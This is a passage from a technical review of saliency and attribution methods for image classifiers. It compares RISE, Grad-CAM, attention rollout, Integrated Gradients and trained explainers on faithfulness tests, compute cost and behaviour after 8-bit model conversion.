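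RISE had one advantage here, because its masks and the deletion test both replace pixels with zero. Zero is a sensible fill for a wafer map, where it stands for the area outside the wafer, but the ranking of the network-specific methods depends on the fill. When Jia and colleagues used a blurred copy of the image instead, the two transformers dropped from the best two places to the worst two, and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM came first. They didn't repeat the test for RISE, so its lead remains untested with the blurred fill.

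The new ranking doesn't show that ResNet18's maps are good. The blur test has no random-order baseline, and ResNet18 may lose confidence faster than the other models when any part of a wafer is blurred. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise, which would penalise rollout for finding the cluster precisely.

RISE needed 4,000 forward passes for each map, while rollout needed one. In Angelakis's experiment, RISE used only 128 masks and did worse than rollout on deletion. Sampling noise is between five and six times smaller with 4,000 masks, which may explain much of the difference between the experiments, although their models and images also differ. A slow method can be worth the computation, but it may not be when run with far fewer samples.

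### The order changes on photographs of products

The advantage of RISE didn't carry over to a second dataset. Jia and colleagues took four networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, one of each design, and trained them to separate good products from defective ones in MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of items such as leather, carpet and transistors. They tested the explanations on 200 images of defective products.

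| Network | Own method | Deletion, own method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, own method | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny | Rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

Grad-CAM beat RISE on the deletion test for three of the four networks, using one forward and one backward pass where RISE used 4,000 forward passes. On the insertion test, RISE led on two of those three. On the fourth network, ViT-Tiny, RISE won on deletion and rollout won on insertion. The winner therefore differed between the two tests on three of the four networks.

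Jia and colleagues suggest that the networks represent images differently because of their earlier training, and that this affected RISE. The task may also have contributed. A blank region in a photograph of leather can look like a defect, so hiding parts of the image needn't lower the score for "defective". RISE would then get nearly the same score for every mask and have little basis for ranking regions. The deletion test would have the same problem. Finer masks didn't solve it, but the team tried them on only 50 images.

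Rollout overlapped best with the true defects, scoring 0.244 out of a perfect 1, but had the worst (highest) deletion AUC of the network-specific maps. An inspector judging the maps by eye might well have preferred Rollout. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers on this task, and each result comes from a single trained model, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the wafer ranking can fail than it does for a new ranking.

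### Rollout against maps for a particular class

Rollout has a harder time against methods that use the class score. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compared it with three such methods on the same ViT-B/16. Their own method, BiCAM, gives patch j in a given layer the score

mⱼ = Σₕ αₕⱼ (vₕⱼ · gₕ)

Here h is an attention head, and αₕⱼ is the class token's attention to patch j, after a step that makes the attention less concentrated. The vector vₕⱼ is what the patch would contribute to the class token, and gₕ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's content in that head. BiCAM adds up these scores over the last two thirds of the layers.

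Suppose a single head gives two patches attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their products v · g are 1 and −2. Multiplying the weights by these products gives scores of 0.6 and −0.8. The second patch counts against the class, but an attention map would show it as the weaker of two positive patches. BiCAM takes one forward and one backward pass. Like the plain gradient, it measures how the class score responds to small changes, so a negative value doesn't guarantee that removing the patch would raise the class score.

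Su and Luo zeroed the 196 patches one at a time, first in increasing order of importance and then in decreasing order. Their faithfulness score is the AUC for the first order minus the AUC for the second, and higher is better. A random map would score about zero because both orders would be random.

| Images | Attention rollout | Relevance propagation | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.2685 | 0.3404 | 0.3691 | 0.3824 |
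| VOC | 0.1481 | 0.4030 | 0.4270 | 0.4626 |
| COCO | 0.1805 | 0.3980 | 0.4141 | 0.4410 |

AGCAM is another method that weights attention with gradients. Rollout came last on all three collections, though it was clearly better than a random map. It trailed the others by much more on VOC and COCO, where the test images contained more than one class of object. This is expected, because rollout produces the same map for every class.

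BiCAM's lead over AGCAM on ImageNet is less secure than the combined score suggests. AGCAM did slightly better on the usual deletion test, scoring 0.1607 to BiCAM's 0.1654 (lower is better). BiCAM had the better combined score because the class probability stayed higher when the least important patches were removed first.

Su and Luo's results also show a conflict between locating the object and being faithful to the model. They softened the attention with a temperature of 2 because it gave the best localisation on VOC, with an overlap of 0.370 with the object. A temperature of 3 reduced the overlap to 0.206 but raised the faithfulness score from 0.4626 to 0.4900. Using all the layers instead of the last two thirds also reduced overlap and raised faithfulness.

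Wu et al. and Angelakis also found that gradient-weighted attention did better than plain rollout. This is the most consistent result across the studies, and gradient weighting needs only one extra backward pass. Similar methods can still take very different amounts of time. Su and Luo report that BiCAM ran 8.4 times faster than the relevance-propagation method, which must store intermediate scores for every layer.

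### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues ran the broadest same-model comparison, applying thirteen post-hoc methods to eight networks trained to classify ordinary photographs. They used the same 1,000 images throughout. Rollout and one other attention method worked on only one network, which left eleven methods for the full comparison. Because all the methods are post-hoc, the benchmark can test whether slow methods are better but can't rank built-in explanations.

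Nine of the methods averaged between 21 and 57 milliseconds per image. The other four, Integrated Gradients, RISE, LIME and occlusion, took between 0.48 and 11.0 seconds. LIME hides groups of neighbouring pixels at random and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. The small differences among the fast methods mean little, because software overhead must account for some of their times. For example, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, yet it took 20.9 milliseconds, less than the 31.9 for a single plain gradient.

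Nishankar and colleagues conclude that slower methods do not give better explanations, but they base this on a graph of time against localisation. Localisation here means how often the highest point of the map fell inside the box around the object, and even random points do well on this test. A slow method could be more faithful and still do badly on it if the network relied on the background.

The localisation ranking also varied between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 between pairs. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 and 55% with EfficientViT-B2.

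Grad-CAM's advantage shrank in a stricter test, in which Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell inside the object's exact outline. A random map would average 18%. On Swin-B, a larger relative of Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM had scored 100% with the box, but only 51% of its map fell inside the outline. No method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network.

One of the two faithfulness measures, faithfulness correlation, hides random sets of pixels. On this measure, all the averages fell between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between the eleven methods (p = 0.57).

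This result is unsurprising given the settings. Each set contained 224 randomly scattered pixels out of the image's 50,176, less than half a percent, and changing so few pixels usually has little effect on a network's output. The program also used only 20 sets per image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the observed correlations varied about as much from image to image, by 0.22 to 0.25. The measure for a single image was therefore hardly distinguishable from noise.

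Nishankar and colleagues somewhat overstate their case when they compare average scores with the variation between single images, because averaging reduces noise. With 1,000 images, the standard error of an average would be only about 0.007, so a score of 0.085 would be well above zero. Their stronger evidence is that no method kept its advantage. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.085 on one network and −0.041 on another.

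They took the absolute value of every score, which may have made the methods harder to tell apart, because strong evidence against the class then looked the same as strong evidence for it. If hiding a pixel raises the class score, a signed map can show this with a negative score, but the absolute value wrongly implies a drop. This penalises methods whose signs carry information, such as Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

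The second measure, faithfulness estimate, hides 448 pixels at a time in the order of the map's scores and correlates those scores with the change in the output. It separated the methods better, though not significantly after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Here are its averages over the eight networks for seven of the methods, sorted by time. The other four methods' averages fall within the same range.

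| Method | Time (ms) | Average | Lowest network | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 20.9 | −0.039 | −0.328 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.5 | 0.057 | −0.093 | 0.229 |
| Plain gradient | 31.9 | 0.137 | −0.050 | 0.307 |
| Integrated Gradients | 479.6 | 0.050 | −0.056 | 0.213 |
| RISE | 669.9 | 0.109 | −0.009 | 0.243 |
| LIME | 1,488.1 | −0.066 | −0.255 | 0.097 |
| Occlusion | 11,011.1 | 0.079 | −0.045 | 0.234 |

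The plain gradient had the highest average, ahead of occlusion, which took about 345 times as long. It may have benefited from the preparation of the maps, because its map already consists of absolute values and so lost nothing. RISE came second, and its worst result, close to zero, was the least bad of the seven. Over all eleven methods, the rank correlation between time and this average is 0.21, so slower methods were at most slightly better.

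On ViT-B/16, the only network to which all thirteen methods applied, RISE had the highest faithfulness estimate (0.089) and rollout had the lowest (−0.120). Grad-CAM scored 0.013, which put it above rollout, the reverse of what Jia and colleagues found on wafers. This fits the suspicion that Grad-CAM failed on their ViT-Tiny because of where they applied it. Rollout was still the most stable method on ViT-B/16 when the image changed slightly.

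The same method on the same network can give different results in different software. On ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues measured Grad-CAM's sensitivity to small changes in the image as 1.94 with one program and 0.27 with another. They attribute the gap to the program and the layer it used, so results from different papers may not be comparable even when the method and network are the same.

### Who won, by which test and at what cost

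The table includes Angelakis's result for comparison. The passes are those needed for one map by the winning method.

| Study | Network and images | Same model for every map? | Test | Winner | Passes for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelakis | qZACH-ViT, medical images | Yes | Deletion and insertion | Gradient-weighted rollout, ahead of the built-in map | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Two B-cos transformers, photographs | Yes | Localisation | DAVE, ahead of the built-in map | 50 forward, 50 backward |
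| Jia and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, wafers | Yes | Deletion and insertion, zero fill | RISE | 4,000 forward |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny, products | Yes | Deletion | Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet18 and Swin-Tiny, products | Yes | Insertion | RISE | 4,000 forward |
| Jia and colleagues | DenseNet121, products | Yes | Deletion and insertion | Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward |
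| Jia and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, products | Yes | Deletion | RISE | 4,000 forward |
| Jia and colleagues | ViT-Tiny, products | Yes | Insertion | Rollout | 1 forward |
| Su and Luo | ViT-B/16, photographs | Yes | Deletion in both orders | BiCAM | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Nishankar and colleagues | Eight networks, photographs | Yes | Faithfulness estimate | Plain gradient on average, not significant | 1 forward, 1 backward |
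| Jia and colleagues | Four networks, wafers | No | Deletion, zero fill | ViT-Tiny with rollout | 1 forward |
| Jia and colleagues | Four networks, wafers | No | Deletion, blur fill | ResNet18 with Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward |

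## Can a faithful explanation be made cheap?

RISE had the best scores on the wafer images, but it needed 4,000 forward passes for each map. Better calculation methods can get the same precision from fewer passes, and some networks allow a shortcut for computing Integrated Gradients. A developer can also do most of the computation once, by training a network to produce the maps.

### How many masks RISE needs

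A RISE score is an average of N numbers, one for each random mask. If each number has a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a variance of Nσ², because the masks are independent. Dividing the sum by N divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The typical error is therefore σ/√N.

For the made-up classifier that needs only one lobe, the lobe's true score is 0.25 higher than the background's. With N masks, the error in this difference is about 1.2/√N, or 0.11 for 128 masks, so RISE will nearly always rank the two correctly. But a real image with 196 patches may have many score differences that are ten times smaller, and measuring those equally well would take 100 times as many masks.

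Two independent runs of RISE show how much noise is left. If V is the variance of the true scores across the map, the expected correlation r between the two maps is

r = V / (V + σ²/N), or r/(1 − r) = N × V/σ²

so r/(1 − r) grows in proportion to the number of masks.

Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, ran this check on Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. The average correlation between maps from independent runs was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. Given the 32-mask result, the formula predicts 0.67 for 1,024 masks. It also implies that a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks.

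They also report a "self-consistency" that rose from 0.30 to 1.00 over the same range. This presumably compares each partial map with the final map of the same run. If so, it must reach 1.00 at the last mask however noisy the final map is, so reaching 1.00 doesn't show that the map is reliable. On the same assumption, the formula predicts 0.30 at 32 masks, which matches their result.

These numbers don't apply directly to image classifiers. The masks for Aurora had 18 by 36 cells, while Petsiuk and colleagues used 7 by 7 for photographs, and a map with fewer cells should need fewer masks. Anyone can repeat the check on another classifier without extra passes, by computing one map from half of the masks and another from the rest. A high correlation between the two maps shows that the noise is small, but the maps could still be unfaithful to the classifier.

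Koprolin and colleagues also changed the RISE formula to subtract the average score from every score, and the average mask value from every mask value, before multiplying the two. For the classifier that needs one lobe, each lobe then gets ½ and the background gets 0 instead of ¾. The noise in the difference between lobe and background, relative to the size of that difference, falls by more than half. In this example, the same precision takes between a fifth and a quarter as many masks, and the only extra computation is a few subtractions.

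### Where to put the steps of Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients has no random error. Two runs with the same settings give the same map, so comparing runs can't measure its precision. Its error comes from approximating an integral with a finite sum, and depends on how many gradients the program computes and at which points.

Suppose a classifier needs three patches at once, so its score is the product abc of their values. As all three values rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each patch at point α is α², which averages ⅓. Taking the gradient at the end of each of four equal steps, the last of which ends at the picture itself, gives an average of 0.469, an error of 41%. Taking it at the middle of each step gives 0.328, an error of 1.6%. Matching that with endpoints would take about 96 gradients. For smooth functions, doubling the number of steps halves the error with endpoints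 and quarters it with midpoints.

Real networks can be less smooth. Suppose the class score rises steadily from 0 to 1 within the first 2% of the path and then stays flat. With 32 steps, sampling at the end of each interval puts the first gradient at 3.1% of the path, after the rise, so the map is blank. Sampling at the midpoints puts the first gradient at 1.6%, where it counts for too much, and the attributions add up to 1.56. The total should be 1, so the completeness check would catch both failures, but it can't detect errors in individual pixels that cancel out in the sum.

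Koprolin and colleagues used 64 midpoints and checked completeness in nine cases. The gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the output ranged from 0.02% to 2.97%, and was at most about 1% for the forecasts of humidity over the Alps. A few dozen well-placed steps can therefore be enough even for a large model, at least when the reference is a blurred copy of the input, as it was here.

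### Starting a search from a good guess

Some methods search for the important regions. A greedy search over 64 regions first shows the network each region alone and keeps the one with the highest class score. It then tests each of the other 63 together with the first, and so on until it has ranked them all. This takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes. The first choice can also be arbitrary, as it is for the classifier that needs both lobes, because every patch scores 0 on its own.

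*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the search from a promising set of regions. Its method, TRACE, draws many random sets of a fixed size and scores each with a forward pass. Regions that recur in the best sets become more likely to be drawn in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the best set found becomes the start of the ranking. Because TRACE scores whole sets, it can find two lobes that are useful only together.

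They report that their starting sets improved greedy search on three image classifiers, even when they counted the passes used to find the sets. In one example with a model that answers questions about pictures, the insertion AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.889.

TRACE mainly improves the ranking. If the starting set settles the first 10 of 64 regions, the rest of the search still takes 54 × 55 / 2 = 1,485 passes, which is 595 fewer than a full search. TRACE therefore saves passes only if finding and ordering the set takes fewer than 595. The saving is much larger for a user who needs only a small set of regions that supports the prediction, because TRACE can return that set and skip the search.

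### A network with a shortcut for Integrated Gradients

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth showed in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) that removing the bias terms from certain networks makes it possible to compute Integrated Gradients with one forward and one backward pass.

The derivation is short. A linear layer without a bias term doubles its output when its input doubles, and so does ReLU. A network made only of such layers therefore satisfies

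F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0

Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to x gives α∇F(αx) = α∇F(x), so for α above 0 the gradient at αx is the same as at x. Every step on the path from an all-zero reference has the same gradient, and the average of identical gradients is just the gradient at the image:

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

For example, the function F = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) outputs 4 for the input (3, 2), where its gradient is (2, −1). Input times gradient gives attributions of 6 and −2, which add up to 4. At half brightness the output is 2 and the gradient is the same. Adding a bias of −3 inside the ReLU lowers the output at full brightness to 1 and makes the gradient zero for the first three quarters of the path from (0, 0) to the input. Integrated Gradients then gives 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, but input times gradient still gives 6 and −2.

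The shortcut works only if the reference is zero in the numbers the network receives. Many programs subtract the average colour first, so a zero reference is an average-coloured image instead of a black one. The output must also be the logit, because softmax probabilities don't scale with the input. Ordinary vision transformers don't qualify even without bias terms, because neither their attention weights nor their normalisation layers scale in this way.

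Removing the bias terms can also reduce accuracy. The results of Böhle and colleagues imply a loss of about 2.6 points for an ordinary ResNet-50. A developer would have to retrain the classifier, and the resulting map takes less compute but is only as faithful as one from Integrated Gradients.

### Training a network to draw the map

An amortised explainer leaves the classifier alone. Møller and colleagues attach a small network, called Ra-NEM, which reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a score for each pixel. They train only this added network. For each training image:

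1. Ra-NEM produces a map.
2. The program adds random noise to the scores and selects the k highest-ranked pixels, where k is a random number between 1 and the number of pixels.
3. It replaces all other pixels with black, noise or a blurred copy of the image, chosen at random.
4. The classifier processes the altered image, and training adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

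The insertion AUC is the average height of the insertion curve, and each random k gives the height at one point. Averaging this training objective over many values of k therefore gives the insertion AUC. Møller and colleagues used six values per image because computing the whole curve every time would be far too slow.

A small change in a pixel's score usually doesn't change the ranking, so the objective has no useful gradient. Ra-NEM's program selects pixels outright in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the selection were gradual.

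*Learn to Rank* solves the same problem by letting each region occupy several ranks at once, which makes the selection a smooth function of the scores. With two regions, the usual settings and no random noise, a score difference of 0.3 gives the higher-scoring region 54% of first place, and a difference of 3 gives it 82%. The paper's explainer, AHA, ranks grid cells during training because ranking single pixels could reward it for exploiting quirks of the classifier. The grid varies from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 cells.

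AHA is also trained on a different objective from Ra-NEM. It minimizes the deletion AUC minus the insertion AUC, while Ra-NEM's objective rewards only keeping the right pixels. Keeping either lobe is enough for the classifier that needs one lobe, so Ra-NEM's objective doesn't favor ranking the second lobe above the background. AHA's objective does, because the score drops sooner when both lobes are removed first.

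Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with RISE and Integrated Gradients on four networks. The scores are insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, so higher is better, and the times are in seconds per image.

| Network | RISE: score | RISE: time | Integrated Gradients: score | Integrated Gradients: time | Ra-NEM: score | Ra-NEM: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.568 | 9.235 | 0.397 | 0.046 | 0.607 | 0.003 |
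| ConvNeXt | 0.253 | 14.203 | 0.332 | 0.081 | 0.468 | 0.005 |
| VGG16 | 0.532 | 16.599 | 0.313 | 0.115 | 0.395 | 0.002 |
| ViT | 0.336 | 11.303 | 0.456 | 0.124 | 0.506 | 0.005 |

Ra-NEM was thousands of times faster than RISE and scored higher on three of the four networks. However, its leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on the ViT didn't reach the strict significance level that most of the other differences did. Five further training runs on ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all above RISE.

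On VGG16, Ra-NEM performed clearly worse than RISE. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts the map without measuring how the classifier responds to that image. RISE measures this response thousands of times. Ra-NEM also gives users no warning when the predicted map is wrong.

AHA depends even more on prediction. It has its own image network and doesn't read the classifier's internal features, so once trained it can draw a map without running the classifier. Its maps can therefore miss changes in the classifier, as an experiment in *Learn to Rank* shows. After AHA had learned to explain a vision transformer, the researchers trained that transformer further on pictures of sunglasses with a small white circle added. The transformer learned to rely on the circle, but AHA's map kept highlighting the usual features of sunglasses. The map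 highlighted the circle only after the researchers had adjusted AHA for a few steps using the altered transformer's gradients.

On the original transformer, a ViT-B/16, AHA scored 0.473 in 16 milliseconds, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.369 in 251 milliseconds. TIS, which removes sets of the transformer's tokens and needs many passes, scored 0.496 in 1.17 seconds. Adjusting AHA for three steps on each image raised its score to 0.527 but took 547 milliseconds, more than twice as long as Integrated Gradients.

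### Does it only learn to pass the test?

An explainer trained on deletion and insertion scores will do well on those tests whether or not the tests measure faithfulness. It might learn only which pixels change the classifier's output most when blacked out.

Møller and colleagues reply that they varied both the fill value and the number of visible pixels during training, so Ra-NEM couldn't adapt to one version of the test. They also point to other measures, such as how much of the image must be removed to change the predicted class. On ResNet50, this was 16.8% when pixels were removed in Ra-NEM's order and 24.2% in RISE's. This is rather weak support, because it is another deletion test with a black fill.

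Their better evidence comes from an experiment on the fill value. They trained one version of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt using only noise as the fill, and tested it with blur for insertion and black for deletion. It scored 0.465, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained on all three fills, so Ra-NEM had not just memorised the effect of a particular fill.

*Learn to Rank* acknowledges that deletion and insertion are proxies, and reports results for ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours. These are the results on the same 5,000 images, with higher scores better in both columns:

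| Method | Optimises deletion and insertion? | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | No | 0.486 | 0.463 |
| TIS | No | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| MDA | Yes, separately for each image | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| AHA | Yes, in training | 0.716 | 0.555 |

AHA came first on both tests, which is a fair answer to the strongest version of the objection. But its lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA went from beating TIS to losing to it. The scales differ, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. Still, both methods that optimise the original test did worse relative to TIS when the test changed, so part of their advantage probably came from fitting that test. ROAD is also a removal test, so neither test can rule out that hiding pixels is the wrong way to measure what the classifier used.

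### How an imitation can beat its teacher

Another kind of training teaches a network to copy the maps of a method that needs a lot of computation. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) did this with Kernel SHAP in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*. Kernel SHAP hides random sets of patches and estimates each patch's average effect on the score over all the orders in which the patches could appear.

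The researchers use a version of CLIP that divides each image into 49 patches. It computes the logit for "cat" by comparing the class token with a vector that represents the word. They apply the same comparison to each patch token and use the resulting scores as the explanation map. Without special training, these scores are poor explanations, so they trained the model on ImageNet both to classify images and to match Kernel SHAP maps made with 500 masked copies of each image.

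They then transferred this ability to other classifiers by adding and subtracting parameters. They trained a second copy of the model on ImageNet without the maps and subtracted its parameters from those of the first. The difference should represent what the first model learned about explaining. They added 0.7 times this difference to CLIP models already trained for other tasks, such as recognising cars or traffic signs, and those models could then produce maps in one pass without further training. Average accuracy over ten tasks fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.6%.

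To test faithfulness, they hid patches in the order the map ranked them and recorded how the same model's predictions changed, using four measures on ten datasets. The one-pass map matched or beat Kernel SHAP with 500 masks in 36 of the 40 comparisons and beat random scores in all 40.

A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose the teacher's score for a patch is y = s + e, where s is the true value and e is noise from the choice of masks, with an average of zero. If the student predicts g, its expected squared error is

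E[(g − y)²] = (g − s)² + Var(e)

The student can't reduce the second term, because the image contains no information about which masks the teacher drew. Its best prediction is therefore s. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the training set has 100 similar patches, the average of their scores has an error of 0.03, while the teacher has an error of 0.3 on every new image. The student is more accurate than the teacher if its error in generalising to the new image is smaller than 0.3.

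Only random errors average out in this way. If hiding patches systematically distorts the teacher's scores, the student learns the distortion too.

The teacher was also very noisy here. Two independent runs of Kernel SHAP with 500 masks shared only about 3.5 of their ten highest-ranked patches, when chance would give about 2. The student shared about 4.4 with the first run. This makes the 36 wins easier to believe but less impressive, since a teacher with many more masks would be harder to beat.

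Part of the map's agreement with Kernel SHAP does not depend on the image. Yoshikawa and colleagues repeated the training with shuffled maps, pairing each image with another image's map. The model still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation with Kernel SHAP, but only 57% of the improvement in finding the most important patch. Much of the ranking can therefore come from a general tendency, such as favouring certain positions, so finding the top patch is better evidence that the map responds to the image.

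The patch scores come from the same forward pass as the prediction, but they don't add up to the logit, which the model computes from the class token. So their faithfulness depends on training and has to be tested.

### How many maps before training pays off

Training an explainer saves computation only if people ask for enough maps. The break-even number is

N = T / (t₁ − t₂)

where T is the training time, t₁ is the time for one map by the slower method and t₂ is the time for one map by the trained explainer.

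Møller and colleagues needed 913 seconds to train Ra-NEM for the ViT. Once trained, it explains each image 11.298 seconds faster than RISE, so it makes up the training time after 81 images. It is only 0.119 seconds per image faster than Integrated Gradients, so making up the training time takes about 7,700 images. A hospital that explains 50 images a day would reach 81 images in two days and 7,700 in about five months.

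| Network | Training time (s) | Break-even against RISE (images) | Break-even against Integrated Gradients (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 700 | 76 | about 16,300 |
| ConvNeXt | 869 | 62 | about 11,400 |
| VGG16 | 980 | 60 | about 8,700 |
| ViT | 913 | 81 | about 7,700 |

These numbers are a fair comparison only if the maps are equally good. On VGG16, Ra-NEM breaks even with RISE after 60 images, but its maps are worse, so a user who cares most about faithfulness has no reason to switch. The break-even point also depends on the slower method's settings. If a quarter of the masks were enough for RISE, Ra-NEM would take about four times as many images to break even.

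*Learn to Rank* gives the number of maps AHA must make before the time it saves per map equals its training time, such as about 14,000 compared with TIS. These break-even numbers count training as 4.5 hours, but training ran on four graphics processors, and making maps needs only one. Counting processor time instead of waiting time raises the number for TIS to about 56,000, ignoring differences between the processors. For Integrated Gradients it would be about 276,000, or 15 years at 50 images a day. With three adjustment steps per image, AHA never breaks even with Integrated Gradients, because each AHA map then takes longer to make.

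A student that copies a compute-intensive teacher breaks even only after users request at least as many maps as the teacher made for training, because each training map takes as much compute as the student later saves on one map. Training the student raises that number further. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so if Yoshikawa and colleagues made maps for all of them, the teacher needed about 640 million forward passes. Transferring the result to ten classifiers would divide that compute among them, so each would have to produce about 128,000 maps to break even.

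Speed is another reason to train an explainer. A doctor waiting at a screen may prefer a map in 5 milliseconds to one in 11 seconds, even if the hospital never recovers the training time. But whenever the classifier changes, the developer has to retrain the explainer, or at least check it against a slower method on the new classifier, because the old explainer can keep producing convincing maps of what the previous version used.

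## What does running on a deployed model show about an explanation?

In the experiments so far, researchers could usually read every intermediate value of the classifier and compute its gradients, but users of a finished product often can't. Developers may quantise the classifier, converting it to 8-bit integers to make it smaller and faster, or keep it on a server that returns only class scores, and some explanation methods then stop working.

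### Which methods still run

Quantisation stores each value as a whole number from −127 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale to recover the approximate value. With a scale of 0.02, both 0.513 and 0.514 are stored as 26 and become 26 × 0.02 = 0.52. Small changes usually disappear in the rounding, so the true gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere. Developers who train a network for 8-bit arithmetic therefore use a substitute gradient that treats rounding as if it changed nothing. The converted model usually has no backward pass, so Integrated Gradients can't run on it directly.

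The usual software for deployed models doesn't provide gradients, but engineers can sometimes add them. *ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) presents an approximate version of Integrated Gradients for accelerator chips in small devices.

RISE and occlusion need only the class scores. Innani and colleagues recommend RISE or LIME for closed vendor models and third-party interfaces. These methods require many requests. If the interface returns only a label, each request shows only whether masking changed the label, which makes the map noisier. *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach* (Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also uses only inputs and outputs. It trains one network to imitate the classifier on altered copies of the input and another to find the important regions.

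Attention rollout and built-in maps depend on what the developer exports. The converted qZACH-ViT still computes attention weights and patch scores, but a user can read them only if the exported file lists them as outputs. Gradient-weighted rollout, which did best on the removal tests for this model, needs gradients as well as attention weights.

### The qZACH-ViT conversion

Angelakis converted 210 trained models, 70 from each of three training methods. Each converted model used 8-bit integers for all 16 of its multiplications by learned weights and floating-point arithmetic for steps such as softmax. The average file size fell by 70%, from 0.988 to 0.296 mebibytes.

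The prediction stayed the same in 99.9751% of 964,920 comparisons on test images and changed in 240. Across 3,600 pairs of built-in maps from before and after conversion, the average cosine similarity was 0.999955, the rank correlation 0.9944 and the overlap of the top 10% of patches 0.9692. Cosine similarity is the least informative measure, because it was still 0.963 after the model's parameters were randomised. The overlap is easier to interpret, and means that fewer than one of the 20 or so highest-ranked patches changed on average.

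The conversion clearly preserved the maps. But the models were already simulating 8-bit rounding before conversion, so the experiment mainly shows that the exported file reproduces the simulation. It doesn't show how much converting an ordinary full-precision model would change the maps.

Angelakis adds that no label changed when the model's original decision margin was more than twice the largest error in that image's logits. This follows from arithmetic, since the gap between two logits can't shrink by more than 0.02 if neither moves by more than 0.01. He nevertheless takes it as evidence that the label changes happened near a decision boundary.

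### Why survival is not faithfulness

A program that draws the same bright spot on every picture, whatever the classifier, would produce identical maps before and after conversion and score a perfect 1 on all three measures. Conversion can also preserve a wrong ranking. In the earlier two-patch example, rounding the contributions of 0.65 and 1.85 to 0.6 and 1.8 would still leave the wrong patch ranked first.

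Faithfulness has to be tested separately, and Angelakis scored all the explanation methods on the source models, not the converted ones. The scores probably also hold for the converted models, because conversion hardly changed the predictions and built-in maps. But he compared the two versions on complete images, while removal tests use images with missing patches. He could have tested the built-in map, RISE and occlusion directly on the converted models, since none of them needs gradients.

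The converted models were also faster. With one processor thread, the time per prediction fell from 6.853 to 4.876 milliseconds (a 1.41× speed-up). With four threads, it fell from 5.870 to 2.456 milliseconds (2.39×). Angelakis warns that the conversion also switched to different software, so integers alone don't account for the gain. The timings cover only the logits, so they don't show whether the map is meaningful.

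### When compression changes the map

Maps can change a lot when developers convert a model that they didn't train for low precision. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, rounded the weights of five convolutional networks to 8 and 4 bits after training. The networks distinguished pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles, and their accuracy fell only slightly. These are the average correlations between each network's maps before and after conversion:

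| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

LIME hides random regions of the image, so sampling noise may be part of why the correlations are low. Running LIME twice on the unconverted network would show how much this noise contributes.

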